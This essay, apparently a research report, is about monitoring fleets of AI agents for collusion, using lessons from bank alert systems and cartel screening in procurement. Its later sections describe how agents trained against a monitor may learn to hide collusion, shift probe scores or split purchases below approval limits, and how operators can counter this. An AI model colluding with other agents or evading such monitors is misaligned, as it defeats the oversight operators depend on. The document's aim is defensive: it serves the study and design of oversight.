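The best probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. About a third of the episodes in that test involved collusion attempts, so roughly 98% of the probe's alarms were correct. Collusion is probably much rarer in a working fleet, in which case most of the probe's alarms would be false.

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 group tasks a day, and agents collude in 1 of every 1,000. That makes 10 guilty groups and 9,990 innocent ones. The precision is

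precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this to the probe's results at two thresholds.

| False-positive rate | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 8.6 | 99.9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 10.0 | 41% |

The stricter threshold misses 1.6 more guilty groups a day but removes 90 false alarms. The second row is uncertain because Mohsin and Rahman had only 3,894 innocent episodes for this measurement, and 0.1% of those is four. Four false alarms are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 0.26%, so the precision could be between 21% and 71%.

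### Half a million pairs

A monitor that compares every pair of agents runs far more tests than one that checks each agent separately. A fleet of 1,000 agents forms 499,500 pairs, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per pair produces about 500 false alarms each time the monitor runs. Five colluding agents form 10 pairs. Even if the monitor flagged all 10, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

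The operator could cap the chance of any false alarm across the whole run at 5%. Each pair would then need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million, and the monitor would miss all but the most blatant collusion. False-discovery control is less strict because it allows some false alarms and limits only their average share of all alarms.

The usual method, which the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts with a p-value for each pair, which is the chance that an honest pair would score at least as high. The operator ranks the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each rank a limit:

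limit = rank × accepted share of false alarms ÷ number of pairs

The monitor flags the last pair whose p-value is within its limit and every pair above it in the list. The invented example below has ten pairs and an accepted share of 10%. The table omits six pairs, all with p-values above 0.21.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | Yes |
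| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.04 | No |

The method flags the second pair, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the third pair is within its limit. A rule that capped the chance of at least one false alarm at 10% would have set a limit of 0.01 for every pair and flagged only the first.

In the fleet of 1,000, a single colluding pair would need a p-value of 1 in 5 million to stand out. An operator who estimates p-values by comparing pairs with honest ones would need about 5 million honest pairs to measure one that small. If ten colluding pairs stood out together, a p-value of 1 in 500,000 would be enough, so the method is better at exposing a ring than a lone pair.

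Dependence between pairs complicates this. Each agent belongs to 999 pairs, so one honest agent with odd habits can set off hundreds of alarms at once. The method limits only the average share of alarms that are false, so an operator could have nine days without a false alarm and a tenth on which every alarm was false, and still be within the 10%. The basic guarantee also holds only when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which may not be true of pairs that share agents. A more cautious version works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/499,500, or about 13.7. A lone pair would then need a p-value of 1 in 68 million. Grouping the alarms by agent first helps in practice, because a reviewer can treat 300 alarms that all involve the same agent as one case.

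### The 90 to 95% figure

Banks have long had the same problem with money laundering. Writers on bank monitoring often say that 90% to 95% of its alerts are false. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives that range as an average. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for a detection software vendor, credits it to the accounting firm PwC but gives no title, sample or method. *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime*, by three McKinsey consultants (Murphy, Robu and Steinert, 2020), puts the share above 90% in most banks, also without data.

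Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, which suggests that up to 96% of alerts led to no report. The real share may be lower, because one report can draw on several alerts. If the average report drew on 2.5 alerts, the share would be 90%. The popular range is therefore believable for large American banks in 2017, though it is a rough estimate that writers often repeat as if it were a measurement.

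The word "false" is also misleading. In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, a bank treats an alert as a false positive if its own staff decide that the activity is not suspicious, so some of those customers may have been laundering money. The figure is also the share of alarms that are wrong, not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, although Furst and Columbia SIPA both call it one. In the fleet with 10,000 tasks a day, 92% of alarms are wrong at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a bank could match the popular figure even with a fairly accurate test.

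### How many reports authorities use

The banks in the survey that kept track reported that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Leaders of the US House Financial Services Committee (2026) still cited that figure in June 2026, alongside a count of about 4.8 million reports filed in 2025. The 4% figure probably understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can search them without contacting the bank. Murphy and colleagues say that authorities do not act on 80% to 90% of reports, but again give no data. The law requires the Justice Department to supply better statistics, but government auditors found that it could not produce them, according to Money Laundering News.

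European figures are also low, though they count different things. A Europol study found that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* counts almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions and 118,408 transactions declared suspicious, or about 3%. In 2023 the unit had received just over 2 million reports and declared 180,578 transactions suspicious, so suspicious cases fell by a third while reports rose sharply. For 2025, van Raak (2026), in *What financial crime as an ecosystem means for compliance*, gives three million reports and just over 92,000 suspicious transactions. German prosecutors sent 41,743 feedback notices to Germany's unit in 2025, but only 4% concerned judgments, penalties and similar outcomes,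 according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*.

The banks' reports look more useful when measured by the share of investigations that involve them. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the IRS, the American tax authority, had begun with a bank report, but 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one. At the FBI, between 16% and 40% of investigations were linked to these reports in fiscal 2024, depending on the crime, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The reports seem to help far more with existing cases than with finding new ones.

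Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) argues that this makes the system a failure, since investigators could get the same records with a warrant. His count of 275 covers only investigations by the tax authority, and most of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of cash transactions above $10,000, which do not imply suspicion. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5.4% of such notices over ten years.

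For a fleet, the tax figures are a reason to store weak alerts where an investigator can search them later, instead of sending each one to a reviewer. Competition authorities have also had more alerts than they could use. Korea's BRIAS gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate, according to the OECD. It contributed to 16 cases between 2007 and 2021, and 13 of those came after an overhaul that finished in 2018. (The CMA gives a lower count, so the two bodies may be counting differently.)

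### Requiring screens to agree

*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several screens together can reduce false positives. The OECD also recommends a series of tests over a single one. Combining screens helps less when they make the same mistakes.

Suppose the operator adds a second monitor, also with 86% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and raises an alarm only if both flag the same group. If their errors are unrelated, the second monitor repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms. The table shows what happens as that share rises. For simplicity, it assumes that the monitors' misses are unrelated, so together they catch 7.4 of the 10 guilty groups.

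| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 1 | 88% |
| 10% | 10 | 43% |
| 50% | 50 | 13% |
| 80% | 80 | 8% |

When the second monitor repeats 80% of the first's false alarms, the pair is about as precise as one monitor alone but catches fewer guilty groups. The 10% row corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09 between the monitors' false alarms. If two transcript monitors ran on the same model, and their false alarms were as correlated as the errors of the copies that Begin and colleagues tested (0.68), each would repeat about 68% of the other's.

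Screens that use different evidence are more likely to err on different cases. For example, an operator could combine a transcript monitor with a test of which files agents open and when. The operator should still measure how many of the monitor's false alarms the file-access test also raises, because a single outage might produce both strange messages and synchronised file access. Measuring this overlap takes a lot of data. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 19 of 1,900 honest episodes, and if the file-access test also flags 2 of those 19, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

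Requiring agreement can also rule out real cases. A tender with only one bidder can be a warning sign, but it has no losing bids for a second screen to examine. A compromise is to require alarms from at least two of three monitors. If their errors are unrelated and the rates are the same as before, this would on average catch 9.5 of the 10 guilty groups and raise 3 false alarms, a precision of 76%.

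### Cheap tests before costly ones

A second test can be slow and expensive if it only examines what the first one flagged. Rerunning a group without its members' messages would be too costly for 10,000 tasks a day but might be affordable for the 109 that the probe flags. If the rerun confirms 90% of the guilty groups and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent ones, it leaves 7.7 true alarms and 5 false ones a day, a precision of 61%. The operator has to measure the 5% false-alarm rate on innocent groups that the probe flagged, since these are likely harder to clear than ordinary ones.

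Another way to improve precision is to run the probe where collusion is more common. Murphy and colleagues report that when American banks investigate at the request of the financial intelligence unit, 95% of the investigations they submit give positive results, compared with less than 2% of alerts without a lead. They also provide no data for these figures, but the arithmetic supports the idea. If an operator ran the probe only on groups that had used a stolen credential, and 10% of those groups were colluding, the same 1% false-positive rate would give a precision of 91%.

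### Adding up evidence over time

A group may never look suspicious enough on one task but look slightly suspicious on many. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total that detects this:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest score − allowance)

Suppose scores are in standard deviations above the honest average, and the allowance is 1. Honest groups usually score below 1, so their running total keeps falling back to 0. A group that scores 1.5, 1.8, 1.2, 2.0 and 1.6 on five tasks has running totals of 0.5, 1.3, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.1. If honest scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 on single tasks would have a false-positive rate of 1% and miss this group on all five tasks. A threshold of 3 on the running total catches the group at the fifth task, and an honest group would cross it only about once in 2,000 tasks.

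The threshold has to allow for repeated testing. A test with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent tries. Mohsin and Rahman dealt with this by limiting the share of honest discussions that would raise an alarm in any round.

Pooling scores over time only works if the group lasts long enough to have a history. Where agents exist for a single task, the operator could add up scores by parent agent or credential instead. Pooling also fails if the errors persist. An honest team whose ordinary work resembles collusion will score highly every day and look more suspicious as its scores add up.

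### Setting the threshold on honest cases

Some of these calculations assumed that honest scores follow a bell curve, which they may not. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption by setting the threshold from the scores of known honest cases. With *m* honest cases in order from lowest to highest score,

threshold = the score at position (1 − false-positive rate) × (*m* + 1), rounded up

With 999 honest cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, counting up from the lowest. If a new honest case resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance of happening. This is true for any distribution of scores.

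The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of honest cases. With one set of 999, the real rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 honest cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them.

The reasoning breaks down when new honest cases differ from the old ones, because they are then no longer equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If a change of prompt raised every honest score by half a standard deviation, a 1% threshold on normally distributed scores would flag 3.4% of honest cases. Mohsin and Rahman saw this kind of failure when they moved their probe and its 1% threshold between committee discussions and code review. The false-positive rate rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4.0%, the fleet in the earlier example would have 400 false alarms a day. The probe still ranked cases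 well, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed the rise in false positives.

The threshold also failed when the instructions were reworded, because honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected. Setting it on a wording that the probe had not seen in training brought the false-alarm rate back to 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%. For a new task, Mohsin and Rahman recommend recalibrating on that task's honest traffic, which requires no examples of collusion.

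However, an operator can't be sure that the traffic it uses to set the threshold is honest. If 1 in 1,000 cases involves collusion, a set of 999 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such case. With a false-alarm target of 0.1%, a single high-scoring colluder in that set would determine the threshold, and the monitor would miss every colluding group that scored lower. Someone therefore has to check the highest-scoring cases before using the set. Cases from agents that cannot communicate are safer to use, but a threshold set on them may not carry over to agents that work together.

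### Choosing a threshold

The operator can start with how many alarms its reviewers can handle. If each review takes two hours, the 1% threshold in the first example needs 217 hours of review a day and the 0.1% threshold needs 34. A team with 40 hours a day can manage only the second. If it chose the first, most alarms would wait in a queue, and whoever picked cases from the queue would in effect be setting another threshold. The operator should time real reviews instead of guessing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports that banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute took an average of 21.41 hours per suspicious activity report, ten times the government's estimate.

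If there are enough reviewers for either threshold, the choice depends on how many more groups the extra alarms catch. Moving from the 0.1% threshold to the 1% threshold adds 91.5 alarms a day and catches 1.6 more groups, which is 57 alarms for each extra group. The average across all alarms at the 1% threshold is only 13 per group caught, so an operator who looked at that average would underestimate how many alarms it takes to catch each extra group.

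Stopping honest agents has a cost too, in delayed work and sometimes in harm to people who depend on it. The lower threshold is worthwhile if a missed group costs more than

break-even cost = (extra alarms × cost of a review + extra false alarms × cost of a pause) ÷ extra groups caught

Suppose a review costs $200 and pausing an honest group costs $300. The break-even cost is then (91.5 × 200 + 89.9 × 300) ÷ 1.6, or about $28,300. If the operator lets agents continue during the review, the break-even cost falls to about $11,400. If each instance of collusion costs $20,000, it would make sense to review every group above the 1% threshold but pause only those above the 0.1% threshold.

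These figures assume that reviewers recognise every real case. If they recognised only half, the break-even cost would double. The break-even cost also depends heavily on the base rate, which the operator may not know. If 1 task in 10,000 involved collusion instead of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 560 alarms to catch each extra group, and those reviews alone would cost over $110,000.

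## When colluders learn the test

Operators set a monitor's thresholds using past cases, so the monitor may stop working once colluders learn what it looks for. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) tested this on Japanese construction firms by telling some of them that their bids looked rigged and explaining why.

### A letter to 107 firms

The firms bid for contracts from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which holds about 9,000 auctions a year. The ministry gives each proposal a quality mark and calculates

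score = quality ÷ price

The bid with the highest score wins, unless its price exceeds a secret reserve price. The researchers adapted the close-bid test to these auctions by comparing the prices of narrow winners and narrow losers, which should be the same on average if the bidders are honest. A cartel can break this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wants a firm with a quality of 150 to win at a price of 95, which gives a score of 1.579. A member with a quality of 155 must bid more than 98.2 to lose. If it bids 98.5, it loses narrowly, with a score of 1.574 and a price 3.7% above the winner's.

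The researchers applied this test to just over 4,000 firms, along with a second one that compares the scores of firms whose prices nearly tie. At least one test was failed by 1,143 firms, when about 400 would have failed by chance. The researchers then inspected each firm's chart by eye and kept the 242 clearest cases, two of which they later dropped. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the remaining 240 were competing honestly, assuming that inspecting the charts was at least as reliable as picking the most extreme test results.

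Firms that often bid against each other might react alike, so the researchers sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups of frequent rivals and matched the groups in pairs. They randomly chose one group from each pair and, on 12 February 2019, sent letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups. Each letter explained both tests using charts of bids by Nippo, a paving company that Japan's competition authority had prosecuted for bid rigging, alongside charts of the recipient's own bids. The other 133 firms received no letter.

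The table shows how far narrow losers' prices exceeded the winners', for firms that had failed the first test.

| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that received it | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Other firms | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The comparison group matters because firms picked for extreme results tend to look less extreme later, even if they receive no letter. To see whether chance could explain the rest of the fall, the researchers repeated the calculation for all 704 ways in which their design could have assigned the letters. The real assignment gave a larger relative fall than about 95% of them. The result on the second test moved in the same direction, but not significantly, and 6.4% of the assignments gave a more extreme result on the two tests together. In an earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) reported a much stronger effect, significant at the 1% level, when they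 measured the change in the test statistic instead of the price gap. The letter probably changed how firms bid, but with only 26 groups the evidence is moderate.

The firms showed little sign of starting to compete. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, although prices usually fall when a cartel breaks up. Instead, losers more often bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose. The ministry gives such bids the minimum quality of 100 or records no quality. If the reserve price in the earlier example is 100 and the losing firm bids 101, its recorded score is at most 0.99. The firm is no longer a narrow loser, so the test excludes its bid, and the winner still charges 95.

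The 2023 draft also reports results from the original close-bid test of recent work, which the letter had not explained. The firms that received the letter showed signs of taking turns both before and after it arrived. The draft presents this result only in charts, and no court has found that these firms colluded. But together with the unchanged prices, the result makes concealment a better explanation than reform.

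The new behaviour carried a risk for the firms, because a shortage of valid bids is itself a well-known warning sign. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that, at least in the short term, a cartel's only other way to pass their test was to lower the winning price, since firms cannot quickly change their quality.

### When the news was public

The letters were private and came from academics who could not punish anyone. Conduct changed more in two cases that reached the newspapers.

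Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they avoided odd eighths such as 1/8 and 3/8. This kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices, a cost to investors, at 25 cents or more. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, dealers followed their pricing convention in more than 80% of the main domestic Nasdaq shares before late May 1994. On 26 and 27 May, newspapers reported research suggesting collusion. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that the gap fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day.

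Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, questions the original inference, which rested on the lack of another explanation for the absence of odd eighths. After the original study, the SEC found stronger evidence. Dealers regularly used odd eighths for the same shares on Instinet, a private trading system, and harassed colleagues who broke the convention on Nasdaq. Newspaper coverage may not have been the only cause of the change, since the SEC also describes a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns that preceded some of the reductions.

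The second case concerns LIBOR, an interest rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow. On 29 May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks were understating their costs. *The Effect of Underreporting on LIBOR Rates* (Monticini and Thornton, 2013) compared LIBOR with the rate on large certificates of deposit, another way for banks to borrow. LIBOR fell by about 0.055 percentage points relative to that rate during the suspected underreporting, then recovered in December 2008 for three-month loans and in March 2009 for one-month loans.

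Kawai and Nakabayashi cite this as a case of banks stopping after publicity, but the delay was six to nine months. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, found that Barclays kept submitting artificially low rates until early 2009. The first recovery came about two weeks after the British Bankers' Association published draft rules requiring banks to audit their submissions, so the prospect of an audit may have mattered more than the article. The financial crisis was also moving interest rates. An end to underreporting would not explain why the three-month gap rose far above its original level before falling back a year later.

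### How a screen can hold a cartel together

A badly chosen test can help a cartel as well as fail to detect it. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows how members can use a regulator's test to punish one another.

Suppose two firms have no costs and repeatedly bid for a contract that pays at most 100. They agree to bid 100 each, so each wins half the time and expects 50 a round. A firm that bids slightly less wins almost 100 once, but its rival then bids 0 in every later round and neither earns anything. If the firms are impatient and value each round's profit at 40% of the previous round's, keeping to the agreement is worth 50 + 20 + 8 + …, or about 83. Undercutting is worth almost 100, so the agreement fails.

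Now a regulator announces that after the third round it will look for sudden changes in the winning price, a common sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed. If the price jumps by more than 10, the regulator investigates both firms and each pays 500. A firm that undercuts in the first round still gains 100, but the price war that follows triggers the test. Because the penalty comes two rounds later, it is worth 80 today, which reduces the firm's net gain from undercutting to 20.

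| | Keep to the agreement | Undercut in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 83 | 100 |
| Regulator looks for price jumps | 77 | 20 |

The firms can now collude for three rounds. They bid 100 in the first two rounds and 90 in the third, so any undercutting in the third round would also make the price fall by more than 10 and trigger an investigation. That investigation would punish the undercutting, which the firms could not do themselves. If nobody undercuts, the regulator sees stable prices and investigates nobody.

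### Why a safe test avoids this

A safe test, which honest actors pass almost surely, removes that punishment. The definition has to hold for each firm separately, so that a firm bidding in its own interest passes even if all its rivals collude. In the example, the firm that undercuts is bidding in its own interest. If it continues to do so, it will pass a safe test however its former partners bid, so they cannot use the regulator against it. Undercutting is again worth about 100, and the agreement fails as before.

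The argument allows for a few mistakes. A firm can always choose to bid honestly during the period that the regulator examines, so the most that a cartel can add to its threats is

extra threat = false-positive rate × penalty

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a penalty of 500, the expected penalty is 0.5, far too little to hold the agreement together. The average harm to honest firms is also at most 0.5. As the regulator collects more data, the false-positive rate of a safe test approaches zero, and so do the threat and the harm. This calculation counts only the penalty. A regulator would also have to include what an investigation costs a firm that is later cleared.

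Ortner and colleagues assess several familiar tests by this standard.

| Test | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden price changes | No | A price war between cartel members also changes an honest rival's bids |
| Spread of bids and gap below the second bid | No | They judge the whole tender, including any honest bidder in it |
| Exchangeability | No | An honest firm may bid differently against a cartel |
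| Conditional independence | Yes, if costs are independent once known differences are removed | An honest firm's remaining errors are its own |
| Less recent work among winners | No | A firm with little work may bid lower honestly |
| Less recent work among narrow winners | Yes | Honest firms cannot control who wins a near tie |
| Missing bids just above the winner's | Yes | An honest firm would raise its price |

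An unsafe test does not always help a cartel. Suppose a regulator checks whether losing bids rise and fall with costs. An honest firm facing a cartel could fail, but any firm can guarantee a pass by tying its bids to its costs, so the cartel cannot force a disloyal member to fail. A regulator can also run an unsafe test first, give a safe test to the firms that fail, and investigate only those that fail both. This procedure is safe because honest firms pass the safe test.

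### What safe tests miss

Ortner and colleagues prove that if a cartel survives a safe test with a large enough penalty, it will adapt so that it almost always passes. A regulator that finds no failures therefore cannot conclude there are no cartels.

The test may still make collusion less profitable. Consider a test for too many near ties. A firm that pays to prepare a bid must expect to earn at least that cost back, so its profit on winning must be at least as large. If rivals often bid just below it, a small price cut would win many more contracts and barely reduce that profit. An honest firm would make the cut, which gives the limit

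largest honest share of near ties = width of a near tie ÷ cost of preparing a bid

If preparing a bid costs 3% of the contract's value and a near tie means a rival bid at most 0.3% below the firm's own bid, an honest firm should see near ties in at most 10% of its auctions. Two colluding firms that always bid the maximum price would tie every time. To pass the test, they must sometimes let the winning price fall, and collusion may then no longer be worthwhile for firms that were only just patient enough to sustain it.

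The researchers think real cartels have adapted to tests of this kind. In about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, close bids were unusually rare, as they would be if firms were avoiding a test for bunched bids. But *Complementary Bidding and the Collusive Arrangement* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, based on testimony from members of a real cartel. The way they arranged cover bids naturally produced both bunched bids and a gap around the winning bid. The field experiment is better evidence of adaptation because the researchers knew when the firms learned about the test.

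### Splitting deposits below a limit

Smurfing, which banks have dealt with for decades, is a simpler kind of adaptation. The American reporting limit of $10,000 in cash is public, so a customer with $28,500 can stay under it by depositing $9,500 on each of three days.

American law counters this in several ways. Banks must add together a customer's cash deposits on the same business day, so visiting three branches in one afternoon does not help. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is itself a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they suspect splitting and the deposits total at least $5,000.

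To find cases that span several days, a bank can keep running totals for each customer and for linked accounts. It can also look for an excess of deposits just below the limit. Suppose a bank expects about 400 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month, based on how many it receives at other sizes, but it receives 640. About 240 of these, or 38%, may come from splitting, although the bank can't tell which ones from the count alone. Ortner and colleagues mention similar findings for company mergers, which bunch just below the size at which firms must notify regulators.

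Either test can flag an innocent business. A restaurant may take in about $9,500 every day, or its insurance may cover only $10,000 in cash. Congress recognised the harm to such businesses in 2019, when it barred the tax authority from seizing money over split deposits unless the money came from a crime or the owner split the deposits to hide some other crime.

Colluding agents could split transactions to stay below an approval limit. If purchases above $10,000 need a person's approval, ten agents could each spend $9,000 on the same project. An operator can make this harder by applying the limit to the project's total spending instead of to each agent or purchase.

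### Whether to keep a screen secret

The CMA wants to publish figures on the leads, investigations and savings its screening produces, but not methods or results that could help firms evade it. It also tells public buyers not to discuss their suspicions with suppliers. In a 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi likewise advise regulators to be careful about sharing details when firms can easily hide the evidence. In *How Municipalities Respond to Evidence of Bid-Rigging* (2024), Kawai, Kono and Nakabayashi test giving the evidence to the public buyers instead of the bidders.

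Complete secrecy would also weaken deterrence, because firms can't fear a screen they have never heard of. The CMA wants its screening to be well known for this reason, and it cites surveys suggesting that enforcement deters between 5 and 28 cartels for each one an authority catches. An authority can announce that it screens bids without explaining how.

A harder problem is that outsiders cannot check a secret screen. Spain's competition authority reports that its models classify at least 90% of cases correctly, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many innocent tenders they flag. A firm under investigation may be unable to show that a shared supplier, rather than collusion, caused the screen to flag it. A former employee may also explain the method to a cartel without the authority finding out, so the authority continues to trust it.

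The case for secrecy depends on the test. A threshold that a firm can avoid by changing one bid should stay secret. A safe test is easier to publish, because Ortner and colleagues' argument already assumes that cartels know how it works. FRAUDAR is also easier to publish, because its limit on how many fake reviews a ring can hide assumes that the ring knows the method. An authority could have an independent auditor run a secret test on planted and honest cases and publish the error rates, after enough delay that cartels cannot use them to find the test's current weaknesses.

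### Agents that train against a monitor

An AI agent, unlike a firm, can adapt to a monitor without knowing that it exists. Training makes behaviour that earns a good score more common. If an alarm lowers the score, an agent can improve it either by not colluding or by colluding in a way that the monitor misses, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Training agents against a monitor can therefore teach them to hide collusion.

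Suppose agents collude in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 86 of them. Penalising those 86 discourages the kinds of collusion the monitor detects, but the other 14 go unpunished and may even earn a reward. If collusion survives training, it will probably resemble those 14. The monitor would still catch 86% of the old attempts, so an operator that tested it only on those would not notice the problem.

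An operator can create the same pressure by accident. If it keeps rewriting a prompt until the monitor stops raising alarms, it has selected a prompt that passes the monitor. Old alerts and reviewers' notes may also end up in the next model's training data, or in files that agents can read.

Agents that know about a monitor can also shift a probe's scores. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores follow one with an average of 3.4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 has a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if a warning lowers only the colluders' scores by 1.

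| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Recall at the fixed threshold | 86% | 53% |

The probe still ranks the agents well, but the threshold now misses almost half the colluders. If the warning lowered honest agents' scores by the same amount, the operator could recalibrate on honest agents that had received the warning and recover the lost recall. This would not help if only the colluders' scores fell.

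### Making evasion expensive

The operator's best protection is to measure something that colluders cannot change without giving up what they wanted from colluding. An agent can reword a message with little effort, so a monitor that depends on wording is easy to evade. It is harder to evade a test that plants faulty code and checks whether a reviewing agent approves it. If the reviewer can't tell the planted faults from its partner's, it has to reject both to pass, so the operator gets honest reviews. A reviewer that recognises planted faults can reject them and still approve its partner's faulty code, so the planted faults need to resemble real ones.

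The operator should also hold back at least one test that it never uses to train agents or adjust their prompts. In the Japanese experiment, the test of recent work served as the held-out test because the letter had not mentioned it. If, after a round of training, the usual monitor's alarms fall from 100 a week to 10 while the held-out test's fall only from 80 to 75, the agents have probably learned to avoid setting off the usual monitor. If the operator then retrains them until the held-out test's alarms also stop, it needs a new held-out test.

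Rotating monitors makes it harder for colluders to prepare for any one of them. If a group can evade one of three monitors and the operator picks one at random for each task, the group has less than a 1% chance of facing only that monitor on five tasks in a row. Running all three every time would catch more, so rotation makes most sense for expensive tests, such as rerunning agents without their peers. Rotation does not help if the group can evade all three at once.

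Uncertainty can also make it harder for colluders to trust each other. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when a Japanese ministry began judging the quality of proposals as well as the price. Winning bids fell significantly, and competition did not explain the drop. The paper concludes that subjective marks made it harder for cartels to discipline their members. Buyers can rarely make auctions openly random, because the public expects them to be transparent, but an operator can vary its own tests.

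Finally, the operator should keep alerts, monitor scores and reviewers' notes out of training data and away from storage that agents can read. This means not training against the cases a monitor catches, even though those are the ones the operator most wants to correct. The operator can often remove the cause instead, for example by closing a shared channel or changing a payment that rewards collusion. If it does train on the caught cases, it should measure recall again on new attempts, because the old figure was measured on the agents before they were retrained.

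## From an alert to a finding

When a monitor flags a group of agents, someone still has to establish whether they colluded and what caused it. Competition authorities treat flagging and proof as separate stages. An authority may open an investigation because of a screen, as the Swiss authority did in See-Gaster, but it normally needs messages, documents or testimony to prove its case. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the European Court of Justice ruled that parallel prices prove collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the court found that the structure of the market could also explain the prices, so the court overturned the finding that producers had coordinated them.

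### Sparing the first to confess

Leniency programmes help authorities get evidence from inside a cartel. The first member to confess usually escapes the fine, and later ones may get a reduction. Idowu and colleagues cite MAN, which revealed a cartel of European truck makers and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion in 2016.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms would each earn another €30 million by continuing to collude. If neither confesses, the authority has a 20% chance of convicting them and fining each €100 million, so each firm's average fine is €20 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of confessing first and paying no fine. The table shows one firm's average result in millions of euros.

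| | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | +10 | −100 |
| Firm confesses | 0 | −50 |

A firm would gain nothing by confessing unless it were offered leniency, in which case it should confess if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will. If a screen raises the chance of conviction from 20% to 40%, silence is worth −10 even when the rival also stays silent, so both firms do better to confess.

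Firms in a cartel seem to respond more to the risk of detection than to distrust of each other. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) lists fine reductions as the strongest incentive to apply for leniency, followed closely by investigations, surprise searches and the perceived risk of detection. It reports that distrust among members has only a moderate effect.

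Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). They fell by 60% at the European Commission, which opened only six cartel investigations between 2020 and 2024, according to *Leniency is back* by the law firm Linklaters. A common explanation is that customers now sue cartel members for damages more often, and escaping a fine does not protect a firm from those claims. If every firm that confessed or was convicted in the example also paid €30 million in damages, a firm would confess only if it thought its rival had more than a 40% chance of confessing. The OECD notes that a fall in enforcement could also mean that there are fewer cartels.

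Leniency applications have since recovered. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 leniency cases decided in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. These figures don't show how many cartels leniency uncovered, because some firms apply only after an authority has started investigating. Authorities also learn of cartels from customers, employees and their own screening. In January 2026 the US Justice Department paid its first whistleblower award, $1 million, for information about bid rigging on an online used-car auction platform.

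### When officials treat a flag as proof

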